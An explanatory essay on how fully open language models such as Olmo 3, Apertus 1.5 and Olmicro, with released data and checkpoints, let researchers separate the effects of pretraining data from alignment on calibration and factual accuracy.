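# Using fully open base models to separate the effects of pretraining data from the effects of alignment

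## Why comparing a base model with its chat version is not enough

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers make a chat assistant in two broad steps. They first train the network on trillions of tokens, mostly web text, to produce a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. They then train the base model on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards until it behaves like an assistant.

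Either step can affect how well the assistant tells true statements from false ones, and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. For most models, nobody outside the company can determine which step caused which effect, because the company publishes neither the training text nor the versions in between. Developers of fully open models release the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the network's weights saved during training) along with the finished model. Much of the work so far uses the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute.

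### The training stages and what each one optimizes

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly standard training sequence for its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the tokens, up to 5.9 trillion, from web pages, academic PDFs and code. The network adjusts its weights to lower the average of −log p(next token), which is high when the network gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team selected or synthesized to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens then teach the network to handle long documents. All three stages have the same objective and differ only in the text and the learning rate. The checkpoint at the end of the third stage is the base model.

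Post-training has three usual parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the network keeps the same next-token loss but applies it to example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to one prompt. In its standard form it minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, π the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy from before the stage, β a constant and σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the model widens the gap between the two answers relative to the frozen copy. Last comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model writes answers, a program checks them, and the update makes rewarded answers more probable. GPT-4 went through an older relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on people's judgements of the answers.

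These objectives affect calibration differently. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it puts probability q on A, its expected next-token loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1−q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Its expected reward, at one point per correct answer, is 0.7q + 0.3(1−q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The next-token loss therefore pushes the model towards the true probabilities, while the reward pushes it towards always giving the likelier answer, though in practice a penalty for drifting from the starting model often weakens the reward's effect. Statisticians call a loss of the first kind *proper*. Even a proper loss only matches probabilities to what people write, so a model trained on it can give a popular misconception high probability.

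"Alignment" here means everything developers apply to a base model to make it an assistant, including SFT, DPO, RLVR and RLHF. This is broader than the usual meaning, getting an AI system to do what people intend, because much of Olmo 3's post-training aims at mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Base training and alignment also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the mid-training mix, so their base model has already trained on assistant-style text before alignment begins.

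### What OpenAI saw in GPT-4

The question comes from an observation in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that post-training "hurts calibration significantly." OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the options A to D. It grouped these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, options given a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time, so the points lie on the diagonal. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's did not.

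RLHF hardly changed average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's set of exams, where the base model scored 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on single exams changed more, with AP Microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7% and the AMC 12 mathematics contest rising from 20.0% to 32.0%, but those changes amount to four questions out of 30 and three out of 25. On TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with false answers that sound right, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement. Whether alignment made the model more truthful therefore depends on the measure, since one round of post-training left average exam accuracy almost unchanged, damaged calibration and improved resistance to common falsehoods.

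Few similar plots have been published since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They cite the GPT-4 report for their claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, but its evidence for this covers only one model on part of one test.

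### What the pair leaves unexplained

GPT-4's two plots support the claim that this post-training made this base model's multiple-choice probabilities less trustworthy. They don't show why the base model was so well calibrated before post-training. The proper loss may be enough by itself, or the calibration may have come from the model's size or from pretraining text full of exam questions with answers.

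*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. It found that base models of a billion parameters or fewer were already remarkably well calibrated, with no significant dependence on size. This supports the training loss as the explanation, at least for that kind of calibration, but it does not settle what the pretraining text contributed.

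Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of GPT-4's pretraining data from the effects of its alignment. OpenAI described the pretraining data as publicly available text plus data licensed from third parties, and declined to give details of dataset construction or training method. *OpenAI*, the GPT-4 entry in a transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records no breakdown of the data. Few other details are known. OpenAI put part of the training set of GSM-8K, a school mathematics benchmark, into the pretraining mix, and portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, got in by accident. OpenAI also did not check the post-training data for TruthfulQA questions, so even the improvement on that benchmark, which looks most like a benefit of alignment, could partly come from leaked test material.

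Adding a second vendor's pair of models does not help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points for vendor A's base model and 8 for its assistant, and 6 and 7 for vendor B's. B's assistant is slightly better calibrated. B's alignment may harm calibration less, or the gap may have grown less because B's base model was already less well calibrated, in which case A's alignment might have done no harm to it either. The vendors differ in data, training recipe and alignment, and we cannot separate the effects of these differences using only these four measurements.

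Real comparisons have the same problem, even between models from one company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, while only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at similar confidence were right. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. Scale may explain the gap, but so could differences in training data or alignment, which are also undisclosed for both models.

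With only open weights, researchers can still improve on the two-model comparison by adding a model from an intermediate stage of alignment. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also compared Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, as one would predict given that pretraining and SFT use a proper loss and DPO does not. Researchers can therefore use open weights to find which stage of alignment harmed calibration, but they cannot explain how well calibrated the base model was to begin with, because Mistral has not published its pretraining data. For some models, even the base-chat comparison is impossible. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

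### Three comparisons that open data and checkpoints allow

Ai2's November 2025 release announcement, *Olmo 3*, argues that publishing only the end result of training hides the context people need to adapt a model. It uses the term "model flow" for the full record of stages, checkpoints, data and code. With this record, researchers can search the training text, test many checkpoints instead of the one or two available for a closed model, and restart training from a checkpoint with different data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of when models begin to side with the user, lists 63 checkpoints for OLMo-3 7B and 85 for OLMo-2 1B, but only two each for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

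| Comparison | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Along one lineage (the checkpoints of one training run, from first step to assistant) | Architecture, tokenizer, and the pretraining that all the later checkpoints share | Data, objective, text format and amount of training, which change together from stage to stage |
| Between lineages | The test, the scoring and the stage (base against base); size, roughly | Training text, architecture, tokenizer, length and schedule of training |
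| After deliberately changing the data | Starting checkpoint, code, number of tokens, schedule | The new data, the text it displaces, and chance variation between runs |

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) ran the same recall test on the four public stages of OLMo 2 7B. Failures per 400 trials fell from 194 in the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. These differences do not isolate the effect of each stage. SFT introduced new text and a new format together, and DPO was applied only after SFT had removed most of the failures, so its small effect is weak evidence of what it would do if applied directly to the base model. The paper calls these contrasts observational and does not attribute the improvement to any single training objective.

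The starting point of the series also matters. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, testing whether it gave less credit to sources with incoherent methods or fabricated statistics. Sensitivity to incoherent methods rose from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 at the end, with a dip to 0.39 after DPO, although the paper calls the rise monotonic. Sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout. This is decent evidence that the stages after SFT did not cause the model's low sensitivity to fabricated statistics, but it doesn't show that pretraining did, because the earliest checkpoint tested had already been through SFT.

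Open checkpoints also let researchers examine earlier stages of a base model's training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) prompted pretraining checkpoints with claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound does badly on this test. The checkpoints switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of improving steadily. A base model's score may therefore depend partly on when training stopped, which can't be detected from a single base checkpoint.

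A single base model can also have several post-trained versions. Olmo 3's base model has assistant versions with and without visible reasoning, and a set called RL-Zero trained from the base model with reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO. Comparing these versions holds pretraining constant while the alignment recipe varies, which is about as close as released models come to isolating the effects of alignment.

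**Between lineages.** In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to separate true from false statements in 20 base models from five families. They tested every model on the same pairs of statements, which differed only in the answer. The probe's error shrank as models grew in every family, but at different rates. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Two doublings therefore remove about two fifths of the error in Qwen3.5 and about a fifth in OLMo-3.

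Alignment cannot explain the spread, because none of these models had been aligned. Differences in training text, architecture or length of training might explain it. The Olmo 3 rate also comes from only two model sizes. Even closely related models differ in several ways at once. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept OLMo 2's tokenizer and most of its settings, but they rebuilt the data, changed the attention pattern and doubled the context window.

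The strongest of the three designs changes the data in a short run branched from a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues call these runs microanneals. They continue training for a few billion tokens on a candidate dataset mixed with web text, and compare the result with the same run on web text alone. In one test, 5 billion of the 10 billion tokens were multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit threads. Accuracy was 58.8% on MMLU, against 55.6% for the web-only run, and 21.2% on GSM-8K, against 22.4%. We can attribute these differences to the data, within the noise of the runs. But the comparison is still between two mixes, since the questions replaced web text that may have been useful for something else. The dose is also small, under 0.2% of the tokens in pretraining, and the test measures benchmark accuracy, which can stay the same while calibration changes,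 as happened with GPT-4.

### Controls only in a loose sense

A fully open base model is not a "control" for alignment in the sense used in clinical trials, nor is one lineage a control for another. In a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so all other differences even out on average. Language model developers each chose their training data along with an architecture, a budget and a schedule, and teams that take great care over data probably take care over the rest too. There are also only a handful of fully open model families, far too few for differences to average out even if the choices had been random.

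Ettinger and colleagues also used benchmark scores to guide their choice of Olmo 3's mid-training data. They worked through five candidate mixes, and the average score on their main suite rose from 49.7 with the first to 53.1 with the fifth. If someone later finds that Olmo 3's data is associated with good question answering, that association partly reflects how the team chose the data.

Microanneals avoid most of this without randomization because the two runs start from identical copies of the same network. But the result is specific to that checkpoint, at that point in its training schedule. A dataset that adds three points to a half-trained 7-billion-parameter model may add nothing to a larger one whose pretraining text already covered the same material.

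## Choosing a model whose training is documented

To separate the effects of pretraining data from those of alignment, a researcher needs the data for every training stage, a checkpoint at each boundary between stages, the training recipe, and the aligned models made from the base model. Few developers publish all four, and some releases that appear to include them have limitations.

The published data has to cover alignment as well as pretraining. If accuracy on medical questions jumps after SFT, the first thing to check is whether the SFT examples contained medical questions, which searching the pretraining corpus won't show. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release that does this well, the Apertus 1.5 models from a Swiss group led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The group published a list of the training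 datasets, including versions and licences, as well as the SFT mixture and the preference pairs.

A checkpoint from the end of a training stage may reflect more than that stage's data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) presents an AMD model with six released checkpoints, one for each major stage. The mid-training checkpoint is an average of the weights from three runs on slightly different data. The pretrained model scored 68.7 on MMLU, the three runs between 69.0 and 69.7, and their average 70.9. Even if we compare with the best of the three runs, more than half of the gain over the pretrained model came from averaging the weights. The six released checkpoints don't include the separate runs, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

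The training recipe matters most to anyone who wants to restart training from a checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, built by a German consortium. The team held the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, at 0.001 for the first 20 trillion tokens and then lowered it to 0.00001 over the next 5 trillion. Training on the same new dataset would therefore change a checkpoint from halfway through the run much more than one from the end. The team also lowered the learning rate to zero in a last stage, saw no clear benefit, and discarded the result, so the last checkpoint of that run is not the base model.

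When a release doesn't include aligned models, researchers have to do the alignment themselves, as with Olmicro, a suite of small models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models and no finished assistants, although Ai2 showed that the smallest ones improve at mathematics with post-training that takes fairly little compute.

### What developers disclose

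In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited what developers disclose about pretraining in 41 model releases from 17 families. They used 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. A release earned a point only if the developer's own documents fully met a criterion, and information about alignment earned nothing. ChatGPT made a first pass over the documents, and both authors then checked every decision. The second author worked from the first's records, so the audit doesn't measure how often two people scoring independently would agree.

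Islam and Zaman classed 27 releases as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. The open-weight group averaged 5.2 points out of 24 and the reproducible group averaged 16.1. The lowest reproducible score, 14, was above the highest open-weight score, 10. The comparison is partly circular, as they acknowledge, because publishing code and data puts a release in the reproducible group and also earns it points.

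All 14 releases in the reproducible group provide training code and enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the data. Only three of them, OLMo 3, K2 and K2-V2, met the criterion for domain composition, which requires the proportions of the main kinds of source, such as news or code. For the other 11, a researcher would have to work out these proportions from the data.

None of the 41 releases met the criterion for train-test overlap. It requires developers to report how much of the test material appears in the training data for every capability benchmark they publish a score on. Meta's Llama 3.1 report describes a method and gives results for its main benchmarks, but it still scored zero because it left out results for some others. A developer that scored zero may therefore have checked some benchmarks for leaked questions, but a researcher can't assume it checked a particular one. With fully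 open data, researchers can at least run the check themselves.

The total scores are a poor guide to choosing a model. Cerebras-GPT, from 2023, has the highest score, 18. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained points for domain composition, web crawling and hardware, and lost points for computing used, computing provider and dependence on earlier models. The domain breakdown is more useful than the name of the computing provider for separating the effects of data from those of alignment.

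A developer can also announce training materials before releasing them. K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, came out on 3 September 2026, after the audit's cutoff. MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses the institute, announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a Reuters story, also listed intermediate checkpoints.

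The download pages were less complete. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* listed the largest model's data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as still to come, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* offered an earlier checkpoint in place of the final one. But IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* described the 7B model's intermediate checkpoints as already out. A day after the launch, Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the promised training data was still missing. By mid-November, Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026) described a release with pretraining data, logs, code and checkpoints from every training stage. It is worth checking that the files are in the repository before building a study around a new model.

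### The fully open families

Three of the families below include mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. For these models, the number of active parameters is a better guide than the total to how much compute they need to run. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

| Family | Base models and training tokens | Useful for this purpose | Main limitation |
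|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | One recipe across sizes, with intermediate checkpoints | Largest model scores around chance on MMLU |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 85 checkpoints for the 1B; SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of the 7B | No domain breakdown that satisfied Islam and Zaman |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B and 32B; up to 5.9T, then 100B, then 50B or 100B | 63 checkpoints for the 7B; SFT, DPO, RLVR and RL-Zero versions; 3.1 adds newer 32B assistants | Only two sizes |
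| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B; 423B to 5.07T, then 100B, then 100B | 1,707 checkpoints over three stages, according to Ai2 | Base models only |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B and 70B; 15T, then 4T for the 8B or 2T for the 70B | Base, SFT, RL and final versions, plus a DPO version of the 8B | The added 4T or 2T includes images and audio |
| Instella-MoE | 16B, 2.8B active; 7.1T, then about 100B, then about 214B | Six checkpoints, from pretraining to final assistant | Mid-training checkpoint is an average of three runs |
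| K2 Horizon | Six models, 0.9B to 375B | Four models share one 22T-token corpus and recipe, according to Xing | Parts of the release came after launch |
| Marin | 8B and 32B | Training code, and enough detail to rebuild the data | No domain breakdown that satisfied Islam and Zaman |
| SmolLM3 | 3B; 11.2T | Matches Olmicro 2.7B on Ai2's benchmark suite after about twice the tokens | Only one size |
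| Soofi S | 30B, 3B active; about 27T | Token counts for every source and stage | Only selected checkpoints; one corpus described only by statistics |

### Exact data and reconstructed data

A published dataset may differ from the text the model was trained on. Developers typically assemble a pool of documents and decide how many times to repeat each source, and the training program then draws from the pool until the run ends. Droste and colleagues report a first-stage pool of about 23 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on about 20 trillion. In the second stage, the model trained on 6.6 trillion tokens from a pool of 6.3 trillion, so some documents were drawn again.

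This matters when the question is about a single document. If the program draws at random, a document that appears once in the first-stage pool has about an 87% chance (20 divided by 23) of having been read by the model in that stage. For a document that appears three times, the chance that the model read it at least once is about 99.8%. These figures are approximate because the team took the sizes of the first two pools from the datasets' web pages, whose publishers count tokens in different ways. The count of tokens the model read is exact, because the team calculated it from the number of training steps.

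An exact record would list the tokens in the order they were used in training. A reconstruction uses the same sources in the same proportions but may contain a different sample of documents. For a question about proportions, such as how much of the mix is encyclopedia text, a reconstruction is as good as the original, since the shares come out almost the same over trillions of tokens. It's weaker evidence about a rare sentence, because the model may have been trained on a sentence the reconstruction lacks, or never trained on one it contains. Anyone searching a released mix, including Ai2's, for a particular fact or test question should first find out whether the download is an exact record or a reconstruction.

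Sometimes the developer can't release part of the training text. Soofi S was trained partly on Genios, a commercially licensed collection of 193 million articles from 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives, and Droste and colleagues publish only statistics about it. Genios makes up 1.3% of the first-stage pool, or roughly 300 billion tokens counting repeats. Droste and colleagues estimate that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the mixture.

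That figure probably understates the problem for a study of factual knowledge. Newspaper archives are full of names, dates and events, so the missing 1% may supply a good share of the model's information about German companies and politics. If Soofi S did unusually well on questions about these subjects, nobody outside the consortium could check whether the answers were in Genios. The gap would hardly matter for a test of general science in English.

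### Which model suits which question

Olmo 3 is the best default for studying what alignment does. It has stage checkpoints, RL-Zero versions, a domain breakdown of its data, and a growing set of published results to compare with. Apertus 1.5 is a good second case because Xu and colleagues applied RLVR before DPO, the reverse of Olmo 3's order. If calibration worsens at DPO in both families, DPO's position in the sequence is probably not the reason.

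Instella-MoE suits a narrower question. Liu and colleagues pretrained it on different corpora from Olmo 3's, but used Olmo 3's mid-training mix and much of its alignment data. If the two models differ on a factual test before mid-training and still differ after much the same later stages, the difference could plausibly come from the pretraining text, though the architecture also differs. Soofi S allows a comparison with the architecture held fixed, because Droste and colleagues copied the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged to measure the effect of their own data against it.

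K2 Horizon is better suited than Olmicro to studying the effect of model size. Four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, while the amount of pretraining text in Olmicro increases with model size, from 423 billion tokens to 5.07 trillion. A difference between Olmicro 275M and Olmicro 2.7B could therefore come from the larger network or from the extra text.

Olmicro is a better choice than Pythia for finding out when an ability appears during training. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or every 5,000 in the long-context stage of the four smaller models. Pythia was built for the same kind of work and remains useful for comparing new results with older papers. But its MMLU scores make it a bad choice for measuring calibration on hard factual questions, because a model that is guessing can be perfectly calibrated by giving every option the same probability.

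Olmicro is also small enough to pretrain again with different text. Ai2 pretrained the 275M model in about a day on one node (a single server) with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or about 190 GPU-hours. The Soofi S run took about 253,000 GPU-hours on the slightly older B200. A university group could pretrain Olmicro 275M on two versions of the corpus, one with encyclopedia text and one without, and run each version three times to measure chance variation. This would take about six days on one node. Mid-training and the long-context stage would add about 50% more tokens. A microanneal can't replace this experiment because it changes too little of the text and does so too late in training.

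Larger models need far more computing. Olmicro 2.7B took about a week on 16 such nodes, over a hundred times as much, so most groups will have to run their experiments on the small models and extrapolate. Ai2 offers some support for this, since a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. But that average covers multiple-choice questions, reading, mathematics and code, and calibration may not follow such a smooth line. The 275M model also averaged only 27.4 on the suite, against 56.5 for the 2.7B, so a change in the data could have no visible effect because the model is too small to have learned the relevant facts.

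Olmicro's architecture is another reason for caution. In Olmicro, 80% of the layers are recurrent, which carry a running summary of the text forward, and only 20% use full attention, which can look back at every earlier token. Ai2 has released some shorter architecture experiments alongside the models, and these may help show how much the design matters. For a result about factual knowledge, a more direct check would be to repeat the most informative data change as a microanneal on Olmo 3 7B and see whether the effect is at least in the same direction.

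## Reading the training mix and finding the alignment data inside it

Olmo 3's base model had trained on some assistant-style text before Ai2 began to align it. Ai2 published the training data, so we can check how much of this text it contained and how the text got there.

### Stage 1 is mostly web pages

Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on Dolma 3 Mix, which has 5.93 trillion tokens from six sources. They drew the mix from a larger pool, so the table also gives the amount available.

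| Source | Tokens in the mix | Share | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive | 4.51T | 76.1% | 8.14T |
| Academic PDFs | 805B | 13.6% | 972B |
| GitHub code | 409B | 6.9% | 137B |
| Mathematical web pages | 152B | 2.6% | 34.1B |
| Scientific preprints in LaTeX | 50.8B | 0.9% | 21.4B |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5B | 0.04% | 3.7B |

The mix repeats the code about three times and the math pages four and a half times, but leaves out about a third of the encyclopedia text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only about one token in 2,400, so anyone looking for the origin of a fact has to search the web pages and PDFs as well.

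For such a search, the released files are a nearly exact record of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues call them reconstructions, but they contain all the tokens used in the training run. The 7B model was trained on the full mix once. The 32B model stopped training at 5.5 trillion tokens, so it was not trained on about 7% of the mix.

None of the six sources consists of question-and-answer pairs or chats. Ai2 held this kind of data back for two reasons. There is rarely enough of it to make a difference among trillions of tokens, even if language models generate more. It also tends to have an outsized effect on benchmark scores, which would make it hard to tell whether another source, such as a new batch of PDFs, had helped. The second reason also makes the model at the end of stage 1 attractive to outsiders who want a baseline.

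The policy applies to whole datasets, not to individual pages. An ordinary web crawl includes forums, help pages and quizzes, and academic PDFs probably include some exam papers. The stage-1 model has therefore seen many questions that people wrote and answered for each other, but mostly not in large collections with a uniform format.

### A fifth of mid-training is questions and instructions

The mid-training data, Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, is very different. It comes to 99.95 billion tokens, so a billion tokens is almost exactly 1%.

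| Kind of text | What it contains, in billions of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions and answers | Reddit-to-Flashcards 5.9, Wiki-to-RCQA 3.0, Nemotron 5.0 | 13.9 |
| Instruction data | Flan 5.0, Tülu 3 SFT 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning traces | Nine datasets, from 0.16 to 1.87 | 8.3 |
| Synthetic mathematics | Five datasets, the largest 10.7 | 19.2 |
| Code | GitHub code 10.0, Python rewritten by a model 10.0 | 20.0 |
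| Web pages and PDFs | Best-rated Common Crawl pages 22.4, science-heavy crawl 5.0, PDFs 5.0 | 32.4 |

Flan is a collection of older academic benchmarks rewritten as instructions using templates. Tülu 3 SFT is a set of example conversations that Ai2 built for post-training. Reasoning traces are worked solutions in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

Questions and instructions total 13.9 + 6.1 = 20.0 billion tokens, a fifth of the mid-training mix. Across both stages, they make up about 0.3% of tokens (20.0 / (5,930 + 100)). Including the reasoning traces raises the share to just under 0.5%.

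The 0.3% share is a poor guide to this data's influence, because all of it comes late in training, in a stage where it makes up a fifth of the tokens and the learning rate falls to zero. Little of the later training is likely to overwrite what the network learns from it, since only the long-document stage follows, and that stage takes 66% of its text from the same mid-training mix. For the 7B model, that is another 33 billion tokens, of which about 6.6 billion were questions and instructions if the proportions stayed the same.

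In the long-document stage, Ettinger and colleagues also inserted synthetic tasks, written by the assistant OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, into some of the PDFs. For one type of task, the assistant wrote a short piece about a phrase from the document in one of twelve forms, including a school quiz, a set of flashcards and a list of true or false claims. The PDFs with this type of task make up about 6 billion of the 50 billion tokens, though most of those 6 billion are presumably from the original documents. A factual test that has the released base model judge claims true or false may therefore use a format the model has already trained on.

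### OLMo 2's mix is simpler

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for Ai2's previous generation of models. Pretraining used 3.9 trillion tokens, about 95% of them from web pages. For mid-training, the team sampled 50, 100 or 300 billion tokens from a pool of about 843 billion, most of it carefully filtered web text.

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists Flan, questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and mathematics as the three kinds of text that were new at this stage. The pool held 17.0 billion tokens of Flan, 1.26 billion of Stack Exchange and 10.7 billion of mathematics. These amounts are not shares of what the models trained on, because each sample drew on the sources in its own proportions.

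OLMo 2's pool has no Tülu 3 conversations, no reasoning traces of the kind in Olmo 3's mix and no synthetic multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. People wrote its Stack Exchange answers, and Ai2 kept only answers with at least five votes to questions with at least three. User votes therefore determined which answers were good enough to train on, whereas Ai2 often used a language model to select answers for Olmo 3. OLMo 2's pool does include some instruction data, from Flan, but outside mathematics its base model has trained on much less assistant-style text than Olmo 3's.

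### Four routes from assistants into the base model

| Route | Where it enters | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and SFT examples without their chat markers | Mid-training | 6.1B tokens |
| Questions and reasoning written by other models | Mid-training | 13.9B and 8.3B tokens |
| A quality filter trained on assistant conversations | Stage 1 and mid-training | Most web text, indirectly |
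| Chatbot text on public web pages | Stage 1 and mid-training | Unknown |

The Tülu 3 conversations are the clearest example. Walsh and colleagues used the Tülu 3 recipe, with small changes, to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. Ai2 then added the SFT examples from that recipe to Olmo 3's mid-training mix, along with some examples it had dropped from the final Tülu 3 set. Olmo 3's *base* model was therefore trained on much the same kind of examples that helped make OLMo 2 an assistant.

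The conversations look different from normal chat data, though, which has special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. When Ettinger and colleagues tried keeping these tokens in mid-training, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.4% to zero, and the score on CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program does, fell from 32.9 to 18.9. The model had learned to print the tokens in its answers, which mostly just interfered with the software that extracts and grades them. With ordinary text in place of the tokens, the scores were 46.0% and 29.7. The conversational layout therefore did little harm, and most of the drop came from the special tokens, which the model had never seen in pretraining.

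The team removed the chat markers and layout and separated the messages with blank lines, but the text still follows the main pattern of a request followed by a helpful reply. A researcher who searches the mid-training mix for chat markers may therefore wrongly conclude that it contains no chat data, and the base model's outputs will seem to confirm this. Searching for the text of known Tülu 3 prompts is better.

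This data changes the base model. On an intermediate version of the mix, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces, holding the total at 100 billion tokens. The average benchmark score was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without. Scores were higher with them in all six groups of tests, including multiple-choice questions outside science, where the score went from 74.0 to 75.7. The experiment removed both kinds of data together, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from instructions alone.

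Synthetic questions bring in another model's judgments of what is true, which are less visible. To make Reddit-to-Flashcards, Ai2 chose forums on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. To make Wiki-to-RCQA, it had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B Instruct write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages.

I worry more about the Reddit questions. An answer about a Wikipedia passage has to agree with the passage, so the model writing it has little freedom. Reddit comments can be vague or wrong, and a multiple-choice question needs wrong options as well as a right one, so GPT-4o mini must often have had to decide which answer was right and make up believable alternatives. By training on these questions, Olmo 3 learned in part to separate true from false the way GPT-4o mini does.

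The Reddit-to-Flashcards data weakens the case for calling Olmo 3 fully transparent. Anyone can read all 5.9 billion tokens, but the model that wrote them is as closed as GPT-4. If Olmo 3 does well on a multiple-choice test of facts, that closed model may be partly responsible, which raises the question of whether its contribution came from its own pretraining data or its alignment.

The reasoning traces raise the same problem. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two more OpenAI models, generated the new ones, and others came from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. When cleaning the older sets, Ai2 filtered out overt references to being a language model, so a search for such phrases will again undercount the model-generated text. Some of the new traces also bear on calibration, since they include exercises in judging a problem's difficulty and evaluating one's own solution. These exercises cover only mathematics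 and code, and their datasets make up less than 1% of the mid-training mix, so any effect on confidence about historical or medical facts is speculative.

### What is already there in stage 1

The quality filter works much earlier in training. Ai2 scored every web page with fastText, a simple classifier based on the words on the page. Ettinger and colleagues gave it OpenHermes, UltraChat, WildChat and ELI5 as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. OpenHermes and UltraChat consist largely of conversations written by language models. WildChat is a million logs of people talking to ChatGPT. ELI5, a set of explanations from a Reddit forum, is the only one of the four that people wrote.

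Within each of 24 topics, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times. Only about a third of the web pages in the pool contributed to the final mix.

A page that resembles a chatbot's answer was therefore more likely to be included, and to be included several times. The filter selects human writing that is explanatory, orderly and responsive to a question, and doesn't add any assistant text. Such writing may also be more accurate than average. If so, the filter would improve factual discrimination, and we would attribute the improvement to "pretraining data". Choosing OLMo 2 instead doesn't avoid the problem, because its web text also passed a quality filter of this type. Ai2 took the idea of using OpenHermes and ELI5 from the project that built OLMo 2's web text.

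Benchmarks also influenced the choice of data at this stage, and this matters even if no benchmark question appears in the data. To decide how much of each topic to include, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixes, then looked for the mix that would lead a model to give the highest probability to the correct answers on a set of benchmarks. The resulting mix strongly favoured science and software.

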